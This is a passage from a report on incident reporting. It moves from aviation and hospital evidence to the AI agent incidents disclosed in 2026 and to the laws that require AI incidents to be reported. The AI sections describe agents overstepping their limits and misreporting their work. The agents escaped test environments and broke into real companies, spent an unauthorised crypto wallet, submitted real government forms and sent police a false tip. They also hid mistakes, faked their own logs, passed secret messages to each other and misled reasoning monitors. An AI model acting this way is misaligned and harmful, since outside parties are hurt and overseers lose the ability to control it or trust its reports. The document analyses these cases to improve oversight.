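There are also too few crashes to separate the causes. If a reporting program had prevented one in five of the large American carriers' 15 fatal accidents from 1987 to 1996, there would have been 12, and a difference of three could easily be luck. Denmark's changes in the law sharply changed the number of reports, which would be ideal for a study, but the country is much too small for an effect on crashes to show. The aviation record is compatible with either a large or a small benefit from reporting.

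### Fixes that began with a report

The case for reporting is much stronger when someone can follow a single hazard from the report to its removal. Stavropoulou and colleagues describe several examples:

- In Australia, reports of liver damage from the antibiotic flucloxacillin alerted doctors, who then prescribed it significantly less.
- The surgical unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore gave "Good Catch" awards to staff who reported hazards. One of the resulting changes was to remove vials of highly concentrated heparin, a blood thinner. Improvements linked to 25 of the 29 awards were still in place when the hospital published its results.
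- Radiotherapy staff at Johns Hopkins hid the treatment settings that a patient did not need at that moment, so that nobody could select them by mistake. Afterwards, nobody reported a treatment given out of sequence.

The US Food and Drug Administration is a larger-scale example. It collects reports of suspected drug reactions from across the country. Between 1969 and 2002, companies or regulators took 75 drug products off the American market for safety reasons. Reports were probably not the only evidence in every case, but a rare side effect may not appear until far more people have taken a drug than any trial could include.

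These cases prove that reports can expose a danger and lead someone to remove it. The heparin case hardly needs a statistical test, because a nurse can't pick up a vial that has been removed from the shelf. But the cases don't show how many people would otherwise have been harmed, or whether a pharmacist would soon have noticed the same danger without a report. A fix may also create new risks. Doctors who stopped prescribing flucloxacillin presumably prescribed something else, so the net benefit depends on how safe the replacement was.

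People also choose which cases to publish. A hospital that removed a dangerous vial has more reason to write about its reporting program than one that spent years collecting reports and changed nothing.

### Too many reports and weak remedies

The main complaint in medicine is that hospitals collect far more reports than they use. England's national system received 612,414 in the six months to March 2012, or more than 3,000 a day, and 1 percent of the incidents had caused severe harm or death. Stavropoulou and colleagues cite an estimate that reporting takes up the equivalent of 1,184 health service employees filling in forms full time. Shojania, a critic cited in *Incident reporting systems*, has called these systems a "frustrating case".

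Hospitals often don't investigate the reports they receive, as the American inspector general found, and staff may never learn what happened to the ones they filed. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (Beecham, Brady and colleagues, 2025) lists a lack of feedback among the problems that persist. But *Planned improvement actions based on patient safety incident reports in Estonian hospitals* (Uibu, Põlluste and colleagues, 2023) found a planned improvement in 83 percent of 1,973 reports from two hospitals, though a plan in a report doesn't prove that anyone carried it out.

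Critics also object that the remedies are too weak. Safety engineers generally prefer to remove a hazard or design a barrier against it, because a reminder works only while people remember it. In the healthcare articles Woodier reviewed, most of the changes were new or revised policies for staff, and none eliminated a hazard or replaced it with a less dangerous one. Some changes improved software, but many of these still relied on a person to respond.

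Railroads have the same habit. Multer and colleagues classified 232 corrective actions that followed from C3RS reports:

| Type of action | Share |
|---|---|
| Administrative, such as a new procedure | 43.5% |
| Symbolic, such as a sign | 27.2% |
| Engineering, such as modified equipment | 15.5% |
| Behavioural | 13.8% |

The teams that reviewed reports often lacked the authority or money to change equipment. They could write a notice, but had to persuade another department to do anything more. Only one railroad had a formal way to track whether fixes had been made, so teams at the others could not learn which fixes worked.

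Weak remedies sometimes help. At a British children's hospital, drug errors fell from 9.8 a year to 6 after two people began checking each medicine before it left the pharmacy. But staff training at a Canadian hospital did not reduce transfusions of the wrong blood type. A hospital that responds to most reports with more training should at least check whether the training works.

### The value of a few discoveries

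Defenders of reporting can answer that its value lies in a few serious discoveries, which studies of average effects are bound to miss. This is a good argument. Suppose a country's hospitals have 4,000 preventable deaths a year, and reports lead to fixes that prevent 20 of them. Chance alone would typically move the yearly total by about 60 in either direction, so nobody would notice the improvement, even though saving 20 lives a year could be well worth the effort.

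If most of the value comes from a few reports, managers should care less about how many they receive and more about whether an expert reads the unusual ones quickly. C3RS reports normally took 30 to 90 days to reach the railroad, although NASA later added a faster route for urgent ones. Pooling reports nationally also makes sense when a hazard is too rare to occur twice at one hospital.

Supporters would still have to show that the discoveries are real and worth their cost. Otherwise they could defend any program, however wasteful, by saying that its next report might be the important one.

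### A study that could settle the question

Freight yards would suit a randomized trial, because they have frequent derailments and, as of 2019, no dedicated freight railroad belonged to C3RS. Researchers could recruit several dozen yards and start the program at a few of them every six months, in random order. The random order would control for regression to the mean, since unlucky yards would be as likely to start late as early. The staggered starts would also help separate the program's effect from the effects of new equipment or rules that reached every yard at the same time.

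The researchers would have to choose the main outcome before the trial began. Derailments above a fixed damage threshold would be a sensible choice, because railroads must report them and crews can't easily hide them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in derailments, the trial would need about 350 derailments in yards without the program and 280 in yards with it, given similar traffic. Yards as busy as Site 1, which had about 60 human-factors derailments a year, counting minor ones, could reach these totals quickly. The trial would need many more yards if they were like Site 4, which had about four a year. Differences between yards would increase the number of derailments needed.

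Because nearly all hospitals already collect incident reports, a trial would have to test how hospitals respond to them. Half the hospitals could handle reports as usual, while the other half received investigators and money for equipment changes. Reviewers who did not know which hospitals had received this support would then search patient records for harm. To detect a fall in preventable harm from 7 to 6 percent of admissions, they would need to read about 9,500 records in each group if patients' risks were independent. They would probably need several times that many, because patients in the same hospital have similar risks.

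Either trial should also log every serious hazard found at sites with and without the program. Independent experts would judge how dangerous each one was, how it was found and whether the fix removed it. If the sites with the program found no more serious hazards than the others, or found them no sooner, that would also weaken the argument from rare discoveries.

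## What have incident reports shown about AI agents?

AI developers have far less experience with incident reports than airlines or hospitals do, and most of the public record on AI agents dates from the second half of 2026. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Developers usually keep a transcript of each run, with the agent's actions and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes as it works. By reviewing these transcripts, developers can find an incident long after it happened.

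### The cases of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models in an environment that should have had no internet connection. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They did so to solve a test question, according to *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026).

OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching its own transcripts for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

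In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration by a contractor, Irregular, had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Another uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. A third broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

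*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own by mid-October. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its first request. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and described the money in its written reasoning as "effectively abandoned". *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes several cases of concealment. Some models aimed to hide their mistakes during training, and one inserted instructions to ignore the developer's messages into the summaries it wrote for its own later use.

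SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a case that OpenAI had kept quiet. Starting in May, OpenAI's agents left about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages and published their findings in September.

The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October were less dramatic but involved government offices. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Claude was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, Claude found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications this way, and the government processed none of them. In the other case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false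 tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Companies that test other developers' models have had incidents too. In October the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, recounts that the agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that did not exist there. They tried to break in and posed as Epoch staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they twice returned to the real one. Nobody was harmed, and both organisations published accounts on 13 November. Trajectory admitted that its oversight had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave.

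### How long the cases stayed hidden

| Case | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the affected party was told | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | Hugging Face and OpenAI |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | From May | Not disclosed | A moderator noticed in June | The moderator, then outside researchers |
| First three intrusions (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July | Anthropic |
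| Fourth intrusion (Anthropic) | January | August | By September | Anthropic |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | Late September | Early October | Anthropic |

The dates for the Hugging Face incident come from OpenAI, which says in its technical report that it detected its models' behaviour. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), however, one of OpenAI's security engineers said at a conference that staff did not realise what had happened until Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it.

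Victims often don't notice incidents. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had detected the intrusion. A developer that waits for complaints will therefore miss some of the most serious cases.

The delays depended mostly on when someone started looking. Anthropic found its first three incidents the day after it began its review, so nearly all of the three months since April had passed before anyone searched. Delay can also let an incident recur. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude filed one visa application in May and the other 19 in August. Anthropic could probably have prevented the rest if someone had noticed the first.

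Long delays in finding incidents also make the recent record look too good. Suppose agents cause ten incidents every month, and developers find 20 percent of them within one month, 50 percent within three and 80 percent within six. At the end of July, the record would contain eight incidents from January, five from April and two from June. Those numbers would make agents seem to have become much safer, even though they were still causing ten incidents a month.

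Forlini reports that most of OpenAI's 19 cases happened in May or June, which makes the record hard to interpret. Those months may have been unusually bad, or OpenAI may not yet have found the incidents from later months. OpenAI has also since blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing, which should have prevented some incidents.

Searching again more thoroughly is a better way to estimate how many incidents remain hidden than using the known detection delays, which can't account for incidents that nobody has found. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly good evidence that few similar intrusions remain in those transcripts, though Claude may have blind spots when it reviews the work of other Claude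 models.

The scan is weaker evidence about other kinds of failure because it looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that quietly falsified data without going online. The visa forms and the police tip, which Anthropic disclosed only in October, also show that a search's findings depend on which runs it covers and which incidents count as serious.

### Why the cases give no rate

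It is now beyond reasonable doubt that agents sometimes break into real systems, use credentials nobody gave them and conceal mistakes. How often they do so is a different question, and OpenAI itself warns that its reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models", as Kobie quotes it. (Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions.)

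Anthropic came closest to publishing a rate, because it disclosed how many transcripts it had searched. It found six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A wider search brought the total to seven out of 481 million, or about one in 69 million, but most of the added runs were unrelated to hacking exercises and gave the model little opportunity to attack anyone.

A useful incident rate counts only the runs in which a model could have attacked an outside system and had some reason to. When Anthropic built a test with a similar misconfiguration and no permitted solution, Claude Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded the malicious package, took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The same behaviour can therefore look almost certain or extremely rare, depending on which runs the analyst counts.

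Other developers' figures are even harder to use. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a system that has checked tens of millions of runs by coding agents inside the company and found each common type of misbehaviour in under 1 percent of them. In ten million runs, that could be anything up to 100,000 cases of each type, though most were presumably minor. A flag from a monitor is also not the same as an incident. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns users that its checks can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

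Politicians have asked for better numbers, with little success. Fortune (2026) reported that two members of Congress asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and that one of them said the company had refused to answer. Casar (2026), a Texas congressman, complained in a letter to Anthropic that the company had not said how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised environment. That number would be of limited use without the total number of runs and the share that were monitored.

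Incident counts are also an unreliable way to compare developers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 come from the documents Anthropic publishes with its new models, and only three come from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking the companies by these counts would penalise Anthropic for publishing more.

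METR also chose its cases partly for how interesting they were. It judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, but the catalogue includes only 18 incidents from those tests. It warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

### More failures or more searching?

A burst of disclosures can come from worse behaviour, better detection or a new policy on what to publish. All three probably changed during 2026. More capable agents were working on longer tasks, but OpenAI's announcement also prompted Anthropic to search, and outsiders were searching too. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers who kept looking after the wiki report found signs of OpenAI's agents on more sites. Those visits had already happened, so the growing list didn't show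 that agents were getting worse that week.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of its training and evaluation runs. This should increase the number of cases it finds, while its restrictions on internet access should reduce the number that occur. If the published total stays flat next year, it will be difficult to tell whether the two effects offset each other or neither measure worked.

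Publication rules can distort the record just as much. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Leaving out similar cases is acceptable to a researcher who wants examples of each type of failure, but it removes the repeats that would show whether a failure is common. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the case for weeks while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

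In September OpenAI adopted a more open policy, so case counts from before and after the change are not comparable. Fried and Sabin report that any employee can now flag a suspected case, and anyone overruled can appeal to senior leaders. The company promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. Complex cases that involve other organisations can take longer, so the public will tend to hear about harm to outsiders last.

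### What the cases suggest about causes

The incidents share some causes. The same contractor built the tests in all four of Anthropic's intrusions, and the Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the contractor also mistakenly gave a Meta model internet access. These cases are therefore largely repeated evidence of one latent condition, and cannot be counted as independent evidence that many companies contain their models badly.

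The misconfiguration made this behaviour possible, but the model's tendencies also contributed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

Impossible or very difficult tasks seem to contribute. The agents at Trajectory Labs were looking for answers that did not exist, and IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* says both developers partly blamed tasks that drove their models to cheat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that training made the cheating worse, because an automated grader rewards cheating it doesn't detect. The hospital data case fits his explanation, since the automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct, but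 it doesn't prove that such rewards caused the behaviour.

Unlike air accident investigators, investigators of AI incidents can also put the same operator back in the same situation many times. Anthropic restarted its models from points partway through the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, unless that evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked the company with the matching name, went ahead much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Stating more clearly which systems are off limits might therefore have stopped Opus 4.7, but would be a less reliable way to stop Mythos 5.

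When Anthropic reran the research model that had stopped by itself, the model kept attacking on most other attempts. In July, Anthropic had cited the model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. That decision may just have been luck, so judging the model by that one run would be outcome bias.

Even with these tools, Anthropic did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 case. It has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents with access to transcripts and staff. An outside investigation is useful because a company investigating its own product has a stake in what it finds.

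### How AI agents differ from aircraft and reactors

One model can run as thousands of copies. Suppose 1,000 pilots each receive a confusing clearance once a year, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of misreading it. About ten will misread it each year, and some will probably report it. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a model face a similar situation, and there is a 1 percent chance that a shared flaw makes them all fail. The expected number of failures is still ten, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

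In that extreme case, 1,000 successful runs provide no more evidence than one, and the 3/n bound would be far too optimistic. Real agents are somewhere in between. Four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, and none stopped after recognising that the company was real, but the research model behaved differently from one run to the next. One advantage of copies is that a developer can fix all of them at once by fixing the model, while retraining thousands of pilots takes much longer.

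Models also change within months, whereas an aircraft type may fly for decades. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models. By the time it published its full assessment in September, it was testing two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time in the replicated tests, down from 80 percent, so the original incidents are already a poor guide to how often the newer models would do the same. The incidents are still useful for choosing what to test, because Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same reckless behaviour in earlier models.

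Another difference is that tests and real use are hard to separate. Most of the disclosed cases occurred in training or testing, and Anthropic's models ran without the safeguards it adds to its public products. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is plausible for the break-ins but less reassuring about the visa forms, where the assignment was routine.

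Tests can also overstate risk. In the replications, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so they might have stopped on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had also written that it was in a simulation when it was not.

An agent's own account of what it did may be false. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. It withdrew that claim in September, admitting that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Mythos 5 had repeatedly disregarded strong evidence that it was using the real internet. When questioned later, it was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

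People's reports have this weakness too, but a false account from an agent can also disable a safety barrier. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Separate monitors that block dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product would have stopped two of the first three incidents. With three cases, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent.

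### Public databases of AI incidents

Several public databases collect AI incidents from many companies. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, has editors review them, and groups all reports about the same incident under one number. In the database's *OpenAI models*, for example, one incident has six reports and another has two. Counting each report as a separate incident would inflate the total, and the number of reports mostly reflects how much attention journalists paid.

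The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that builds its entries from news articles. AI writes the summaries and the explanations of why each entry qualifies. The monitor can process far more news than a few editors could, but its entries record very different kinds of events. The entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes a failure that harmed users, while *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) is about a company reorganisation. The monitor also classed a US government restriction on releasing advanced models as an "AI hazard", in *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). More government precautions could therefore increase the number of entries.

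Entries also vary in how much they cover. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) covers several escapes and break-ins at more than one company in a single entry. Counting entries would give it the same weight as the reorganisation.

Reliance on the news creates a more basic gap. Anthropic's intrusions began no later than January, but none became public until the end of July. Journalists could not have reported them earlier, because neither Anthropic nor the victims it first contacted had noticed. News-based databases tend to contain failures that are visible, involve famous companies or make a good story. An agent that corrupts a small firm's accounts is unlikely to appear in them. Where volunteers submit or edit entries, the totals also depend on how much time they have.

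Users can post about incidents without a journalist's involvement, but the incidents they post are still a selected sample. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study of more than 180,000 transcripts that people shared on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. The study found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour, and a fivefold rise over six months. Cases rose faster than general discussion of AI misbehaviour, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole rise. But people were also using agents more, so the rate per run may not have risen. People are also more likely to share a transcript when something odd has happened, so 698 in 180,000 is not a failure rate.

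These databases can help people find out what kinds of failure have already occurred. A company about to give an agent access to its files could search for cases of deleted data, read the original reports and test its agent for the same failure. A researcher could check whether a supposedly new type of incident has happened before. For either purpose, a few well-described cases are more useful than a complete count.

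## Which AI incidents must be reported, and which fall outside the rules?

The public learned of the 2026 incidents because developers chose to disclose them, victims noticed them, or outside researchers and government testers found them. California and the European Union already had laws requiring developers to report some incidents, but *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, concludes that these laws have important gaps.

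### The rules compared

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 applies to developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". The European Commission said in 2025 that Article 73 would apply from August 2026. Article 73 reports go to national market surveillance authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

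California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York replaced its own definition of a reportable incident with California's. Illinois also uses California's definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the New York law's deadline and start date.

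The newest rules are voluntary. Three US agencies published them in October 2026: the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Near misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities | No | Due to apply from August 2026 |
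| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The same harms; the Commission adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Unclear | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Stolen model or loss of control that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Only some cases of deception | In force since January 2026 |
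| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state agency | As in California | In force from January 2027 |
| US voluntary practices | An AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls | None binding | NIST, NSA and CISA | Yes | Voluntary |

Even a reportable incident may produce little evidence. LawAI, a legal research group, explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* and its companion recommendations for California that an SB 53 report need only give the incident's date, the reason the law covers it, whether the model was in internal use and a brief description of what happened. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests and will instead get a state summary, starting in 2027.

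### What a harm-based trigger leaves out

Most of these laws require a report only after serious harm, so the regulator receives reports of a few accidents and none of the near misses that came before them. Arnold and Llerena add that governments will usually hear about a disaster on that scale even without a report.

Suppose AI agents escape from their test environments 100 times a year, and each escape has a 1 percent chance of injuring someone. A law that requires reports only of escapes that injure someone would produce an average of one report a year. If escapes doubled, the average would rise to two, but even without the doubling, there is a 26 percent chance of two or more reports in a given year. A law that requires reports of all escapes would produce about 200 reports instead of 100, if developers noticed and reported every escape, and an increase that large would be very unlikely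 to happen by chance.

California's deception category applies only if the model's behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", though nobody has to be hurt. A developer can rarely be sure of such an increase soon after an incident. Arnold and Llerena object that the purpose of reporting is to gather the information needed for that judgement, so it makes little sense to require the judgement first.

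LawAI would replace this test with events that people can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. Such events are a better trigger because they leave less to each company's judgement, just as California's hard-braking threshold does compared with counting disengagements.

SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes ways to get similar capabilities from a model below such a threshold, for example by letting it do more computing each time someone uses it. LawAI therefore wants developers of frontier models to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models.

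That would still miss models that people download and run themselves, because the original developer can't see what happens on their computers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that companies that deploy such models should have reporting duties too. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

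### Control incidents and control near misses

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as a case where an agent takes a significant action that nobody told it to take and that breaks a limit its operator had set on the task or on human oversight. The limit can be implicit, and the incident counts whether or not it causes harm, even if nobody outside the company is affected. (The document calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term.)

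A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. An example would be an agent trying and failing to get around a block on internet access.

These near misses come one step earlier than the ones most researchers mean. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses the usual definition, based on the potential for real-world harm. An agent that escapes its test environment and harms nobody is a near miss by that definition but a full incident by the American one, so adding counts made under the two definitions gives a meaningless total.

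The American definition excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking. Hoefer thinks the definition fits the case in which Claude left a practice visa form and submitted the real one. It fits the false police tip less well, because Anthropic had told the model to invent tasks and perform them and could argue that the model was following instructions. The definition also excludes cases in which a system stays within its limits but gives fatal medical advice. A complete record would therefore need reports triggered by harm as well as by loss of control.

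### The Hugging Face break-in under each rule

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of the rules because it was serious but apparently injured nobody. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they left each other secret messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, and an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release, which did most of the damage.

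At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. Three of the four categories clearly didn't apply, because nobody died or got hurt and the damage was far below the law's billion-dollar mark, which left only deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena were uncertain whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, since nobody outside the company knew if the agents had tried to hide their actions. The independent report that described the faked logs came out in late August, after Snow had testified. That evidence makes deception much easier to establish, but someone would still have to show that the break-in demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

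The Office of Emergency Services defended the law by saying it was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair reason to exclude a hacker's theft of payroll data. But the American definition of a control incident also excludes such thefts, because it covers attacks by a company's AI and not attacks on the company.

New York's law was not yet in force. A similar break-in after it takes effect would raise the same doubts because the definition is the same, but a developer that decided to report it would have less time to do so.

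OpenAI notified EU authorities, but LawAI doubts that the AI Act clearly required it to. The Act's definition of a serious incident was written for finished products, and the only listed harm that might fit is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice that OpenAI has signed both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding. It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. LawAI thinks that Sol's involvement probably brought the break-in within the Act and that a report would then have had to cover the internal model as well. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting the break-in.

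In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not notify the EU of this incident. Its Hugging Face notification is therefore better evidence of its willingness to report that case than of which incidents the law covers.

If the October practices had existed at the time, they would easily have covered the break-in, but a developer could have ignored them without penalty. They might also have prompted an earlier warning, since Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, about two months before the attack.

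### GovAI's proposals

GovAI recommends that governments:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- try out safe harbours, which protect those who report candidly and early from some penalties;
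- require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The Hugging Face case supports several of these. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public did not learn that the agent was OpenAI's until OpenAI said so on 21 July. The outside investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. An investigator with legal powers could have asked what OpenAI knew in May.

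Preserving data is particularly important when agents can fake their own logs. The American practices recommend tamper-resistant logs, and LawAI's proposal would require developers to keep evidence of an incident for five years. It would also require them to maintain reasonable detection methods, because otherwise a developer could avoid reporting by not looking for incidents.

California may adopt some of these ideas. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends broader incident reporting and giving the state power to order shutdowns. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "full incident reporting", according to Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026). Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that lawmakers introduced a series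 of AI bills on the first day of the new session in December. A draft federal bill would override state laws on AI model development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it.

### Objections to broader reporting

Near-miss reporting could overwhelm regulators with minor cases. Anthropic's search for intrusions covered about 481 million transcripts. If one in 10,000 contained a near miss, Anthropic alone would have 48,100 to report. Reading those reports at half an hour each would take about 14 people a year, and most would probably describe the same few failures.

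Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who warns that disclosure mandates can fail to produce useful information. He prefers to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Such a narrow rule would repeat SB 53's mistake if "critical" meant harmful.

A better answer is for developers to report familiar near misses as quarterly totals, along with the number of runs and the share they monitored, and to write full accounts only of events that are serious or of a new kind. These figures would give regulators something close to a rate of near misses, which none of the 2026 disclosures provided. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic, aggregated reports for less urgent matters.

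Legal exposure is a harder problem because a candid report may record what engineers knew and when. Hoefer points out that this could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. California's attorney general is already investigating the Hugging Face break-in. A representative of the Future Society, an AI policy group, told Bloomberg Government that good reporting lowers the risk of losing a lawsuit because it helps a company show that it acted reasonably. That may be true of a company that did act reasonably, but a company that ignored an earlier warning has a strong incentive to write as little as possible.

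Reports can also help attackers, since an account of how an agent escaped may describe a flaw that other companies have not fixed. SB 53 therefore keeps reports out of public records and requires officials to weigh the security risks before passing them on. But LawAI notes that the state also can't share a report with other developers exposed to the same failure. A short technical alert, like those NASA sends to people who can fix an aviation hazard, would warn those developers without publishing the whole account.

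Most proposals are weakest on who will read the reports. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports stay in a state agency with limited authority, companies bear the burden of reporting and the public gets little of the benefit. At the August hearing, the chair of California's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The problem extends beyond the United States. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Better definitions won't help much until regulators hire people who can tell a routine failure from an alarming one.

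### Should AI copy aviation?

In American aviation, NASA receives the reports and a separate agency, the FAA, punishes people. As with pilots, the argument for not punishing AI developers who report is strongest for near misses that only they know about, because a regulator can't punish an event it never hears of.

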